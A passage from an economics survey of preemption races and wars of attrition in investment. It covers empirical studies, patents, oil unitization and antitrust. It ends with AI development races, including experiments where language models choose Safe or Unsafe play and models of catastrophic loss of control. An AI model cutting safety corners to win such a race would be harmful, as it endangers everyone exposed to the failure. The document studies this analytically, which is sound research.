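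In both models the firms are identical, so nothing about them determines who should go first. *Investment timing and learning externalities* (Décamps and Mariotti, 2004) studies a war of attrition in which each firm knows only its own investment cost. The only news that can arrive from outside is proof that the project is bad, so both firms grow more confident as long as none comes. A low-cost firm gives up more profit by waiting than a high-cost firm does, so differences in cost can help determine who goes first.

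### Letting a technology mature

A follower can also gain by entering later with a better product. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies two firms that can each launch one version of a new product. Each firm's version improves steadily until the firm launches it, and then its quality stays fixed. The first firm to launch has the market to itself until the other, which has kept developing, launches a better version.

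If leading becomes worth more than following before the leader's best launch date, each firm launches early to preempt the other. If the leader's best date comes first, one firm launches then and the other follows later, in what Dutta and colleagues call a maturation equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the leader earns as much as it would if nobody could preempt it, and the follower earns more than the leader.

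In this equilibrium, the firms lose no profit to racing or to a war of attrition, provided they know which of them will lead. Dutta and colleagues suggest how they might know this when only one of them already sells an older product. Launching would reduce that firm's existing sales, so its best date to lead is later than the newcomer's. The newcomer can show that it intends to wait by letting its own best date pass, leaving the established firm to go first. This contradicts the common view that established firms are slow to innovate because they have more to lose.

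Dutta and colleagues expect maturation when customers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality. Hoppe reports that Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube later corrected this result, showing that firms competing in this way always race if quality improves at no cost. The follower does better than the leader only if development is expensive enough. The prospect of a better product later therefore does not by itself stop a race.

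Sometimes firms expect a better technology that neither of them is developing. Huisman and colleagues assume that it arrives at a constant hazard rate and that each firm can invest only once, at the same cost for either technology, so a firm that adopts the current technology cannot switch later. Suppose that, as in the running example, a lone firm with the current technology earns 0.75Y and two such firms earn 0.5Y each. A firm with the new technology earns Y against a rival with the current one, whose revenue drops to 0.4Y. If both have the new technology, each earns 0.6Y.

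| Chance per year that the new technology arrives | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5% | The firms race to adopt the current technology, and the follower is willing to adopt it too |
| 3.5% to 4.4% | The firms race to adopt the current technology, and the follower waits for the new one |
| 4.4% to 13.1% | War of attrition: each wants the other to adopt the current technology |
| Above 13.1% | Both wait for the new technology and then race to adopt it |

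The boundary between racing and attrition comes from comparing what the leader gains before the new technology arrives with what it loses afterward. Leading is better if

(r − µ) × 0.75 > h × (1 − 0.4)

where h is the arrival rate. The left side reflects the leader's time alone in the market, and the right side reflects its handicap once the follower has the better technology. The two are equal at h = 0.044.

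In the third row, one firm leads and the other lets it in every equilibrium. If both waited for each other, each would do worse than if it had led immediately. As the new technology comes closer, the market moves from a race to a war of attrition and then back to a race, this time for the new technology.

### Telling the two games apart

The timing of investments is weak evidence about which game firms are playing. A long period without investment could be a war of attrition, joint delay, or the ordinary caution of a firm with no rival to fear. Two investments close together can come from a race, or from firms that were each waiting for the other to go first. In Dai and colleagues' model, the second firm enters immediately after the first. *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game* (Margaria 2020) also finds that both investments happen at the same instant when following is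 better than leading and each firm has private information about its own project.

Profits are a better guide to whether firms are in a race or a war of attrition, because a race between identical firms leaves the leader and follower equally well off, whereas a war of attrition leaves the follower better off. Hoppe cites work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which late entrants did better on average than pioneers. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and earlier studies had left out such failures, which made going first look more profitable than it was.

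A war of attrition also differs from joint delay in how a firm's value changes when its rival invests. In a war of attrition, the value jumps because the firm can now follow. In the running example with a second entrant's cost of 50, it rises by 50, the amount the firm saves by going second. Under joint delay, the value would fall because the rival's better product would take customers away, as in the earlier upgrade example.

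Researchers can also look at firms that lose their only rival. Losing the rival should make a firm invest later if it was racing, and sooner if it was waiting for the rival to go first. Hoppe describes such a test by David Genesove, who studied the adoption of offset presses by American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the presses, as expected if the two had been racing.

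Whether a firm does better by letting its rival go first may change over time, even in the same market. Steg and Thijssen (2018) show that two firms that can switch from one market to another may go through both races and wars of attrition as conditions change. Dahl and Stokkereit (2019), in *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*, find that firms race in two separate bands of demand and are reluctant to lead in between. In their model, the follower can copy the leader's technology at a discount or pay full price to try a different one. If the leader's choice has turned out badly and demand is in the upper band, the follower hesitates between these options. This gives the leader more time alone in the market, which makes leading attractive again.

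## What the evidence from markets, science and experiments shows

The models depend on things researchers rarely see. Firms do not publish the value of their option to wait or their beliefs about rivals, and investments they delay or drop usually leave no record. *Unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic games* (Igami and Yang, 2016) adds that preemption is a motive rather than an action. A restaurant that opened early to keep a rival out looks the same as one that opened early because the site was good. Firms also have reason to keep quiet about this motive, since blocking rivals can break competition law.

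Comparing places with many and few rivals does not solve the problem, because profitable places attract more rivals. In Igami and Yang's raw data on Canadian hamburger restaurants, chains seem to prefer having more rivals nearby. Delay is also ambiguous, because a developer who dislikes risk will build less when prices swing widely, even if the option to wait is worth nothing.

### Condominiums and offices

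Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, separated option value from dislike of risk. They studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998, and estimated how the chance that a developer built on an undeveloped site in a given month changed with neighborhood prices, the volatility of those prices, and interest rates. When volatility was one standard deviation higher, that chance was 13 percent lower, the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices.

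If developers hold back because they dislike risk, the number of competitors nearby should not affect how they react to volatility. If they hold back to preserve an option, competition should weaken the reaction. For each site, Bulan and colleagues counted the other projects that developers built within one kilometer over the next four years. At the average count of 23, the same increase in volatility lowered the chance of building by 13 percent. With 50 percent more competitors, it lowered the chance by 9 percent. For the 5 percent of projects with the most competitors, volatility had almost no effect.

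The number of competitors had no clear effect by itself. This makes it less likely that strong local demand simply caused both the competition and the early building, because then building should have been faster where there were more competitors, at any level of volatility.

Bulan and colleagues count Grenadier's model of many firms among those that their result supports. But in that model, volatility raises the investment trigger by the same proportion however many competitors there are, whereas they found that the effect of volatility fades to nothing as competition increases. Their result is closer to a race in which the loser gets very little, where firms invest near the break-even point at any volatility.

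The headline numbers are also less certain than they appear. The change from 13 to 9 percent comes from an estimate that is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, although counting competitors over a longer period gives stronger results. The count uses future projects, which developers at the time could only guess at. The data contain no sites that stayed empty. They also do not identify the developers, so one company could own several of the "competing" projects.

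The Vancouver data also bear on Grenadier's other idea, that falling demand can set off a rush to build. At a given price level, developers built sooner when past prices pointed to either a further rise or a fall. Each percentage point of expected monthly decline raised the hazard rate by about 6.5 percent. Bulan and colleagues see this as support for Grenadier, but a sole owner who expects prices to fall also has less to gain by waiting, so the finding is consistent with a panic among rivals but doesn't show that one occurred.

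Schwartz and Torous (2007), in *Commercial Office Space*, report a similar pattern for offices. They measured competition by how evenly developers shared local office construction. Where competition was greater, developers started more buildings, and volatile rents delayed construction less. Unlike in Vancouver, competition had an effect apart from its influence on the effect of volatility. But the causation could partly run the other way, because a city may have many active developers simply because a lot is being built there.

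None of this shows that the option to wait is worth much to begin with. Laura Quigg estimated in a 1993 study, cited by Bulan and colleagues, that the option made up about 6 percent of the value of undeveloped industrial land in Seattle.

### Opening early to keep others out

Economists often measure preemption directly by building a structural model. They assume that firms play an equilibrium, estimate the profits and costs that best explain the firms' actual choices, and then simulate what those firms would do under other rules.

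Igami and Yang studied how McDonald's and four rival hamburger chains expanded in 400 small neighborhoods of seven Canadian cities between 1970 and 2005. A new restaurant takes customers from the chain's existing ones, which is a reason to expand slowly, but it can also deter rivals from entering the neighborhood, which is a reason to hurry. To remove the reason to hurry, they simulated rivals that opened and closed restaurants as often as before but did not respond to McDonald's. In that simulation, McDonald's did not reach an average of one restaurant per four neighborhoods until 1992, more than ten years later than in the model where rivals did respond.

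The size of this effect depends on what "no preemption" means. When Igami and Yang removed the rivals, McDonald's expanded faster than in their main simulation because it had more customers to itself. They also tried open-loop strategies, in which each chain fixes its opening dates in advance. This removed the need to hurry in Jennifer Reinganum's model, but here it produced a burst of openings in the first few years and then almost none, because each chain tried to plan an earlier date than the others.

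A chain that fills a neighborhood with outlets may keep rivals out permanently, whereas the leader in the running example has the market to itself only for a while.

Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, used this difference to test for preemption without relying on a full model of the industry. They studied the spread of drive-in movie theaters across the United States between 1945 and 1957. In small and large markets, firms could predict fairly well how many theaters there would eventually be, so entering early would not change much. In a mid-sized market, an early theater might discourage the next one. If preemption matters, early entry should therefore be unusually common in mid-sized markets, and Gil and colleagues found that it was. Ordinary profitability does not obviously explain this pattern.

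In their 2021 working paper, they estimated that preemption raised the number of early entrants in mid-size markets by up to 50 percent. The estimate is up to 40 percent in the version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*. According to the working paper, preemption did not change the number of theaters in the long run.

### How much value haste destroys

The same working paper gives one of the few estimates of rent dissipation in a real market. Entering too early raised the theaters' entry costs by 5 percent on average and lowered the firms' expected value by 1 percent. By comparison, the race in the running example cost the two firms 17 percent of their combined value.

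A large change in when a firm invests can have only a small effect on value. Near the firm's best date, the gain from waiting a little longer almost equals the cost, so investing somewhat too early loses little value. The loss grows quickly only when a race pushes investment far from that date. The 1 percent figure is also an average, and markets where preemption hardly mattered probably lower it.

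The evidence from hospitals is similar. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, estimated a structural model of when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance scanners. Competition considerably changed both the purchase dates and the hospitals' payoffs. Most of the change came from business stealing, which is the loss of patients to a rival that also has a scanner. Preemption, the further effect of hurrying to get a scanner first, accounted for a statistically significant but small share.

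This division resembles the earlier one between the loss from a second entrant and the loss from haste, which each made up about half of the total in the running example. For the hospitals, even an agreement that ended the race would have left most of the effect of competition in place. However, the model has to assume how hospitals weigh money against other aims, and many American hospitals do not operate for profit.

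Business stealing can do substantial harm even without a race. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* models the Japanese market for the same scanners and concludes that hospitals and clinics buy too many, because each counts the patients it will attract but not those that others will lose. In its simulations, taxing scanners or limiting purchases would make society considerably better off.

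The evidence from drive-ins and scanners suggests that haste causes modest losses, but two industries are a small sample, and in both a late entrant could still do reasonable business. In theory, losses are worst where second place is worth little.

### Waiting for someone else to drill

Oil exploration is the standard setting for the opposite problem. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter studied federal leases in the Gulf of Mexico in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996). A company that bought a lease had five years to start drilling or lose it. Owners of neighboring leases could learn something about their own chances from its first well. Hendricks and Porter found that the rate of drilling fell after the start of the lease and rose as the deadline approached, as expected in a war of attrition with a time limit.

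A deadline can have this effect even without a rival, though. The owner of an isolated lease also holds an expiring option, and will put off drilling until late in the term if waiting is valuable. Late drilling suggests free riding only if neighbors also learn from each other's wells.

Charles Hodgson's *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* estimates a structural model in which North Sea companies can either drill or wait for the results of nearby wells. In simulations, removing the incentive to wait for others brought exploration forward by about a year. As with the hamburger chains, the accuracy of this figure depends on how well the model represents what companies believed.

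Hamburger chains also learn from each other. *March of the Chains* (Yang, 2012) found that Canadian fast food chains over the same years moved into markets where others had done well and avoided those where others had failed. A chain unsure about a neighborhood could therefore gain by letting a rival try it first. The two studies find reasons both to hurry and to wait in the same industry, but their estimates don't show which was stronger in a given neighborhood.

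The clearest war of attrition in this group is over which firms leave a market first. American movie theaters lost audiences as television spread between 1949 and 1955. Takahashi (2011), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, shows that theaters stayed open at a loss if they expected to outlast their competitors.

### Races for scientific priority

Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a result first. Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti (2017) model this in *Researcher's Dilemma*. In their model, each researcher has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret. Working on it longer makes the paper better, but a rival with the same idea may publish first. Researchers therefore stop improving their work sooner than they would without rivals.

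Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) tested this reasoning in *Race to the Bottom* using data from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank. The database records objective measures of each structure's accuracy, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of projects without relying on citations or opinions.

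Hill and Stein predicted each project's importance from what was known about the protein beforehand. The more important projects attracted more competing teams. This competition led teams to finish those projects faster and produce less accurate structures.

The pattern might arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first. If the proteins themselves were the cause, these scientists' work on important proteins should have shown the pattern just as strongly, but it showed much less of it. The two groups of scientists may also differ in other ways, since the comparison is not an experiment.

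In the investment models, a firm that builds too early loses profit, and most of the loss is its own. A hurried structure also harms researchers who had no part in the race but later rely on the structure or have to redo it.

### Preemption in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs, knows every player's costs and can remove rivals. Steven Anderson, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2010) did this in *Preemption Games*. Participants watched a project's value move by geometric Brownian motion and decided when to seize it. As in Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, costs were private and the first to act took everything.

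In the experiment, competition greatly lowered the project value at which people invested. The player with the lowest cost usually won, as the theory predicts. Changes in the growth and volatility of the project's value clearly affected people investing alone but barely affected those with rivals, which matches the evidence from the Vancouver sites with the most competitors. Support was weaker for the prediction that players with higher costs would demand a smaller margin above their costs before investing.

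This experiment provides the cleanest evidence that rivalry itself shortens delay, because the groups differed in no other way. But second place was worth nothing, the assumption most likely to produce a race, and the players risked small sums that they did not have to raise from anyone.

### People and language models in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward one step, while Unsafe moves it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earns 1.4 more than Safe each round, whatever the other player does. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knows in advance when it will end.

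The company that is ahead wins 100, or the two split the prize if they are level. The winner, or either company in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The expected payoffs for a nine-round race are as follows.

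| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

The last column shows undercutting in the laboratory. A company that chooses Unsafe just once gets half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, even in the most dangerous version of the game. If both companies keep doing this, they end up far worse off than if both had stayed safe, except when the risk is low.

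Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 338 participants. Before the experiment, they predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later.

They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was players' reaction to their opponent. When a player had chosen Safe in the last round and was level with the opponent, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

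The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again rise slightly with a lead. The game's rules could also explain the result more simply than fear of falling behind. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payoff from Unsafe without risk.

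The experiment also does not show that competition makes people take risks, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. The game has no option value in the usual sense, because players learn nothing about the technology by going slowly.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, put language models into this race, with each model playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

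GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human average, but it played differently from people. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it predicted almost nothing about this model's. People also differed from each other much more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two.

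Telling a model that its executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran two of the models in races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies rose, but the payoffs also changed, so these races don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

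It is doubtful how strategic any of these choices are. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q changed its play, depending on which letter stood for which word. They call their findings exploratory. The study is informative about how these models play this game, but much less so about how a company would act.

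### The missing test of joint delay

Developers, restaurant chains, theater owners, biologists and participants in laboratory experiments seem to have moved sooner because of rivals. Under the theory of joint delay, a few large firms that each have profits to protect can hold back together, but nobody has shown this happening in comparable detail.

Evidence supports one part of that theory, that firms with existing revenue move more slowly to protect it. When Igami and Yang simulated chains whose restaurants took no more customers from each other than from rivals, McDonald's reached an average of one restaurant per two neighborhoods five years sooner. Joint delay also requires each firm to hold back because it expects its rival to respond quickly.

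The usual methods would have trouble detecting joint delay. Igami and Yang assume that chains play the same equilibrium in all neighborhoods of the same type, and they infer the type partly from how many restaurants open. If chains were waiting for each other in some neighborhood, the model could misclassify that neighborhood as unprofitable. Joint delay can't occur in Anderson, Friedman and Oprea's experiment, because the players start with nothing to lose and the first to invest takes everything.

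The AI race game comes somewhat closer. Two players who both stay safe share a large gain, but either can break away for a quick profit, and the other can respond in the next round. Players react strongly to an Unsafe move, which could make breaking away unattractive. An experimenter could test this by varying how quickly players learn of each other's moves and seeing whether they break away more often when they find out later.

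## How contracts and property rights have stopped races

Without an agreement, firms can delay together only while each expects the other to hold back. A property right or a contract can give them a firmer reason to wait. In the running example's new market, the two racing firms are together worth 31.7 when demand reaches 6.26. They would be worth 38.1 if one had a secure right to lead, and 43.8 if a single owner held both projects.

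### Giving the whole opportunity to one firm

Abramowicz's *Patent Auctions* sets out the economist Yoram Barzel's 1968 argument that competition can make innovations appear too early. Barzel's case is the same as the race for a patent on the whole market, in which firms invest at break-even (Y = 4.67) and keep none of the option value.

Barzel suggested in a footnote that the government could grant or auction the exclusive right to a potential innovation before anyone spent money on it. In the running example, the right would be worth 20.5 at Y = 4.67, and its holder would wait to invest until Y reached 8.21. A firm that had paid 20.5 for the right at auction would still wait that long, since money already spent does not change the best time to invest. Its payment would transfer the value of waiting to the government instead of letting that value disappear.

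Barzel's argument assumes that the innovator captures all the benefits. If others benefit too, innovators have a reason to act too late, and Barzel accepted that, on balance, innovation could come either too early or too late. Abramowicz thinks these outside benefits are so large that a delay caused by a patent should count as a harm to society.

Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, replied to Barzel that patents already do what such an auction would do. An inventor can apply for a patent long before the invention is useful, because the application only has to describe something that works. Chester Carlson, who invented xerography, could at first make only poor copies, but his patent covered any better machine that used the process. Kitch compared this to mineral claims in the American West. A prospector who found ore at the surface could claim the exclusive right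 to mine there without showing that mining would be profitable. Nobody else then had a reason to invest in the site without the holder's agreement, so the holder could decide when and how to develop it.

Courts enforce this right but can also narrow it. George Selden's patent covered the combination of an internal combustion engine with the other basic parts of a car until 1911, when an appeals court limited it to the type of engine he had used. Kitch warns that compulsory licensing, which lets rivals use a patent at a regulated price, would take away the holder's control over development.

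Patents also expire. American patents lasted seventeen years when Kitch wrote, which he thought was enough if development took about five. But his own list of inventions includes the automatic transmission, which someone could have patented in 1904 and which reached the market in 1937. That patent would have expired in 1921. In the running example, demand that starts at break-even has only a 29 percent chance of reaching 8.21 within seventeen years. Abramowicz points out that if a holder waits for better conditions, too little of the term may be left to make development worthwhile.

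### The race to make the claim

Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith objected in 1980 that with early patents, firms would race to claim the patent instead. Suppose a firm in the running example has to spend 10 on research to get the exclusive right to invest. The right is worth 10 when demand reaches 3.42, so competing firms would claim it then and the winner would expect no profit. A firm without rivals would wait until demand reached 9.03, then spend the whole 110 on research and investment.

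A claim preserves more value when nobody anticipated the opportunity. If one firm discovers the opportunity when demand is already at 6, the right is worth 36.7, and the firm keeps 26.7 after paying 10 for the research. If several firms notice the opportunity at the same time, each may spend 10 trying to be first.

The settlement of the American West is the best-known case of a costly race to claim property. According to Whitney's lecture notes *Economics 357*, the Homestead Act of 1862 let a settler buy 160 acres for $1.25 an acre after living there for six months and making suitable improvements, such as growing fruit trees. People therefore started farming early, at a loss, to secure the land's future profits. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) is a standard reference for the view that this rush destroyed wealth.

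Suppose a plot will be worth $1,000 once a railroad arrives, and farming it before then loses $100 a year. Ignoring interest, a settler would accept up to ten years of losses to claim it. If many settlers want the plot, one will move in ten years early, and the losses will cancel the land's whole value. Whitney's notes quote the conclusion that premature farming destroyed a large part of the value of American land. Some value survived because some settlers were better at homesteading than others, just as a firm with a cost advantage keeps some profit in a preemption race.

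Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, answers the objection for patents. A firm that claims a patent ten years earlier also loses it ten years earlier, after which anyone may use the invention. The race therefore transfers some of the patent's value to the public instead of wasting it. Duffy compares this to economist Harold Demsetz's proposal that companies compete for a monopoly franchise by offering customers better terms. The argument does not apply to homesteads, because ownership of land does not expire. It is also weaker for inventions that take decades to become profitable, since the holder may let an early patent run out without developing anything.

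An auction would avoid the race to claim, but officials would have to define inventions that nobody had made yet. Kitch preferred the patent system because inventors define their inventions themselves. Abramowicz also expects officials to struggle to choose when to hold an auction, and reluctantly concludes that patents are probably better overall.

### Sharing an oil field

Oil moves underground, and in the United States it belongs to whoever pumps it out. When several companies hold leases above the same field, each has a reason to drill quickly and draw oil from under its neighbors. Fast pumping lowers the pressure that drives oil to the surface, which leaves much of the oil trapped.

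The companies can avoid this through unitization, an agreement under which one of them operates the whole field and all share the net revenue. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a trade journal's estimate that, in some types of field, early unitization could raise oil recovery to between two and five times what unrestricted drilling would produce. On the Slaughter field in Texas, the companies could agree only to unitize 28 areas separately. They then drilled 427 wells along the boundaries, at about $360,000 each, just to stop oil from moving between areas.

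Companies often failed to agree to unitize even though all could gain. A unitization contract has to fix each company's share permanently, because once the field operates as a whole nobody can tell which lease the oil came from. The shares depend on estimates of what each lease is worth, and each company knows its own lease best. In talks over the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. A company that thinks the others undervalue its lease may gain by holding out. The others cannot easily buy its consent, because every company has a reason to say its lease is better than it looks.

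Small companies in Texas had another reason to refuse. Regulators let them drill more wells per acre than large companies and based production quotas partly or wholly on the number of wells. This allowed small companies to drain oil from neighboring leases, an advantage they would have lost in a shared field.

Lambrecht and Perraudin suggested that secrecy keeps racing firms from making a deal, and evidence from oil fields supports this. Libecap and Wiggins find that oil companies agree easily before they drill. Nobody yet knows who has the best lease, so the companies can divide the revenue by acreage.

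The rules for forming a unit differed between federal land, which covers much of Wyoming, and private land in Oklahoma and Texas.

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies could form a unit | Before drilling | After developing the field | After developing the field |
| Consent needed | A majority | 63% by acreage, from 1951 | Everyone |
| Share of oil from fully unitized fields, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
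| Share in 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for the size of each state's fields and how depleted they were. They estimated that federal rules raised Wyoming's share in 1975 by 59 percentage points relative to that of Texas, and that Oklahoma's rules raised its share by 14 points. These figures may also reflect other differences between the states. For example, federal leases were larger, so fewer companies had to agree.

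Comparisons within each system give clearer evidence. On older federal fields where companies had drilled before negotiating, talks dragged on or collapsed much as they did in Texas, which suggests that early agreement mattered. In Oklahoma, Libecap and Wiggins found that 134 of 261 sampled unitized fields had less than unanimous consent. Under the Texas rule, the companies that refused could have stayed out.

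The small companies that opposed private contracts also lobbied against compulsory rules, and in Texas they were strong enough to block the rules throughout the period. Oklahoma's first law, passed in 1945, required 85 percent consent. The federal government met no recorded opposition when it introduced its policy in 1930, and as the landowner it earned more royalties when companies wasted less oil.

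A contract does not end every conflict. Libecap and Smith (1999), in *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements*, use Alaska's Prudhoe Bay field to show how a badly designed agreement can lead to disputes and further waste. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that unitization is not always better than competition, because no contract can cover everything and members who share control of a field can obstruct each other.

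### Paying a rival to go second

A deal is easier to make when two firms know each other's costs. Grasselli, Leclère and Ludkovski (2012), in *Priority option*, calculate what a firm would pay in advance for the right to lead. In the running example, this right is worth 6.3 when demand is at 6.26, because its holder can safely wait to invest until demand reaches 8.21.

The other firm loses nothing by accepting second place. Grasselli and colleagues' formula gives it 15.9, the same as in the race, although they write that a firm assigned the follower's role is worse off when demand is low. The firms therefore have 6.3 to divide, and a payment of about 3.2 would split it equally.

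The right is worth most, about 13.8, when demand is near 9.3. It is worth nothing above 14.0, where both firms would invest immediately anyway. The holder would invest immediately at a demand of 10, but between 11.2 and 14.0 it would do better to wait. If it invested in that range, the follower would enter almost immediately. The holder therefore waits either for demand to fall, which would give it longer alone in the market, or for demand to grow enough for two firms.

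The deal may still fail because, as Huisman and colleagues point out, a leader has no reason to pay once it has invested. If the leader pays in advance, the rival could take the money and then invest first. The deal works if a court will enforce it, or if the rival hands over something it needs to invest first, such as a patent or a permit.

### Making second place better

Licensing can weaken a race even if neither firm promises to wait, because the loser can share in the benefits of the winner's success. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) study two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser may later license or copy. With this possibility, the usual conclusions about research races may not hold. They find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

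The size of the royalty matters. Suppose, in the running example, the leader's technology would cut the follower's entry cost from 100 to 50, and the follower pays a single royalty when it enters.

| Royalty | First investment at Y = | Second investment at Y = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At random, above 12.32 | Immediately after the first |
| 24 | 8.21 | 9.14 |
| 50 | 5.48 | 12.32 |

If the license is free, the firms end up in the same war of attrition as before, when the second entrant paid only 50. A royalty of 50 takes the follower's entire saving and makes leading more attractive, so the race starts earlier than it would without a license. At a royalty of about 24, leading at 8.21 is worth as much as following, and the first firm can invest at its best moment.

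The firms would have to agree on this royalty before either invested. Once the leader was in the market, it would want to charge close to 50, and the firms would race to become the leader if they expected this.

### What customers lose and what the law allows

An agreement that makes firms richer by delaying a product also makes customers wait for it. Customers gain the difference between the most they would pay for the product and its price. To compare this gain with the firms' profits in the running example, the next table values it at Y = 6.26 in the same way as the profits.

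| Arrangement | Value to the firms | Value to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 31.7 | 49.9 | 81.6 |
| Agreed leader | 38.1 | 43.2 | 81.3 |
| One owner of both projects | 43.8 | 26.7 | 70.5 |

Agreeing on a leader gives the firms 6.3 and costs customers 6.7. Joint ownership costs customers much more because a single owner delays the second project until demand reaches 24.63. The license with a royalty of 24 leaves both sides better off than the race, at 46.9 for the firms and 56.4 for customers, because it makes the second project cheaper and starts it earlier.

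In other models, too, a race is not necessarily bad for society. Petrakis (1994), in *Technology Diffusion in a Differentiated Industry*, finds that when competing products are imperfect substitutes, firms always adopt a cost-saving technology later than would be best for society, so further delay would make things worse. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find that if customers gain only moderately from imitation, firms still race under the best level of patent protection.

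Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to stay out of a market. American courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to divide a market as illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, whatever its effects. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development, or investment". An agreement among AI companies to slow down could therefore raise the same legal questions. Firms that hold back independently do not break these rules, because they have made no agreement.

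The US Supreme Court considered payments for delay in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). The maker of a patented drug had paid companies that planned to sell cheaper versions, and those companies had agreed to stay out of the market until 2015. The court ruled that such payments can violate antitrust law even when the drug maker holds a patent, but that judges must assess each case individually.

The law is more permissive toward agreements that reduce waste or benefit customers. The European treaty exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Texas antitrust rules effectively banned unitization until 1949, so oil companies there needed a change in the law. Unitization was easier to defend than a payment for delay, because a jointly run field can produce more oil in total.

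Patent pools, in which companies share their patents, are harder to judge. In the early twentieth century, many companies held patents on closely related ways of refining oil into gasoline. Kitch argues that a pool let each company improve the others' processes and avoid paying to invent substitutes. George Priest, another legal scholar, would have banned pools from including competing inventions that companies made later. By then the companies had already paid for the research, and a pool would deny customers the lower prices that competition could bring.

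## Whether a shared catastrophe stops the race

A firm that invests in a bad project usually bears the loss alone. In Thijssen and colleagues' model, for example, the leader's failure costs the follower nothing. But some AI developers and researchers fear a failure that would harm everyone, in which people lose control of a very capable AI system. A company that had held back would then suffer as much as the one that had gone ahead.

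The risk of a shared catastrophe could make every competitor more careful. It could also leave the race as fast as before, because a company that holds back is still exposed to that risk if a rival goes ahead. Recent models support both possibilities.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, surprisingly, when teams know more about each other.

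### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a catastrophe to a preemption race between two states. Each is developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and the first to deploy it is the leader. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. If I is the leader's sunk cost, the payoffs are

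Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is worth more when V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear in this threshold. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The leader's payoff is positive, however, only when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

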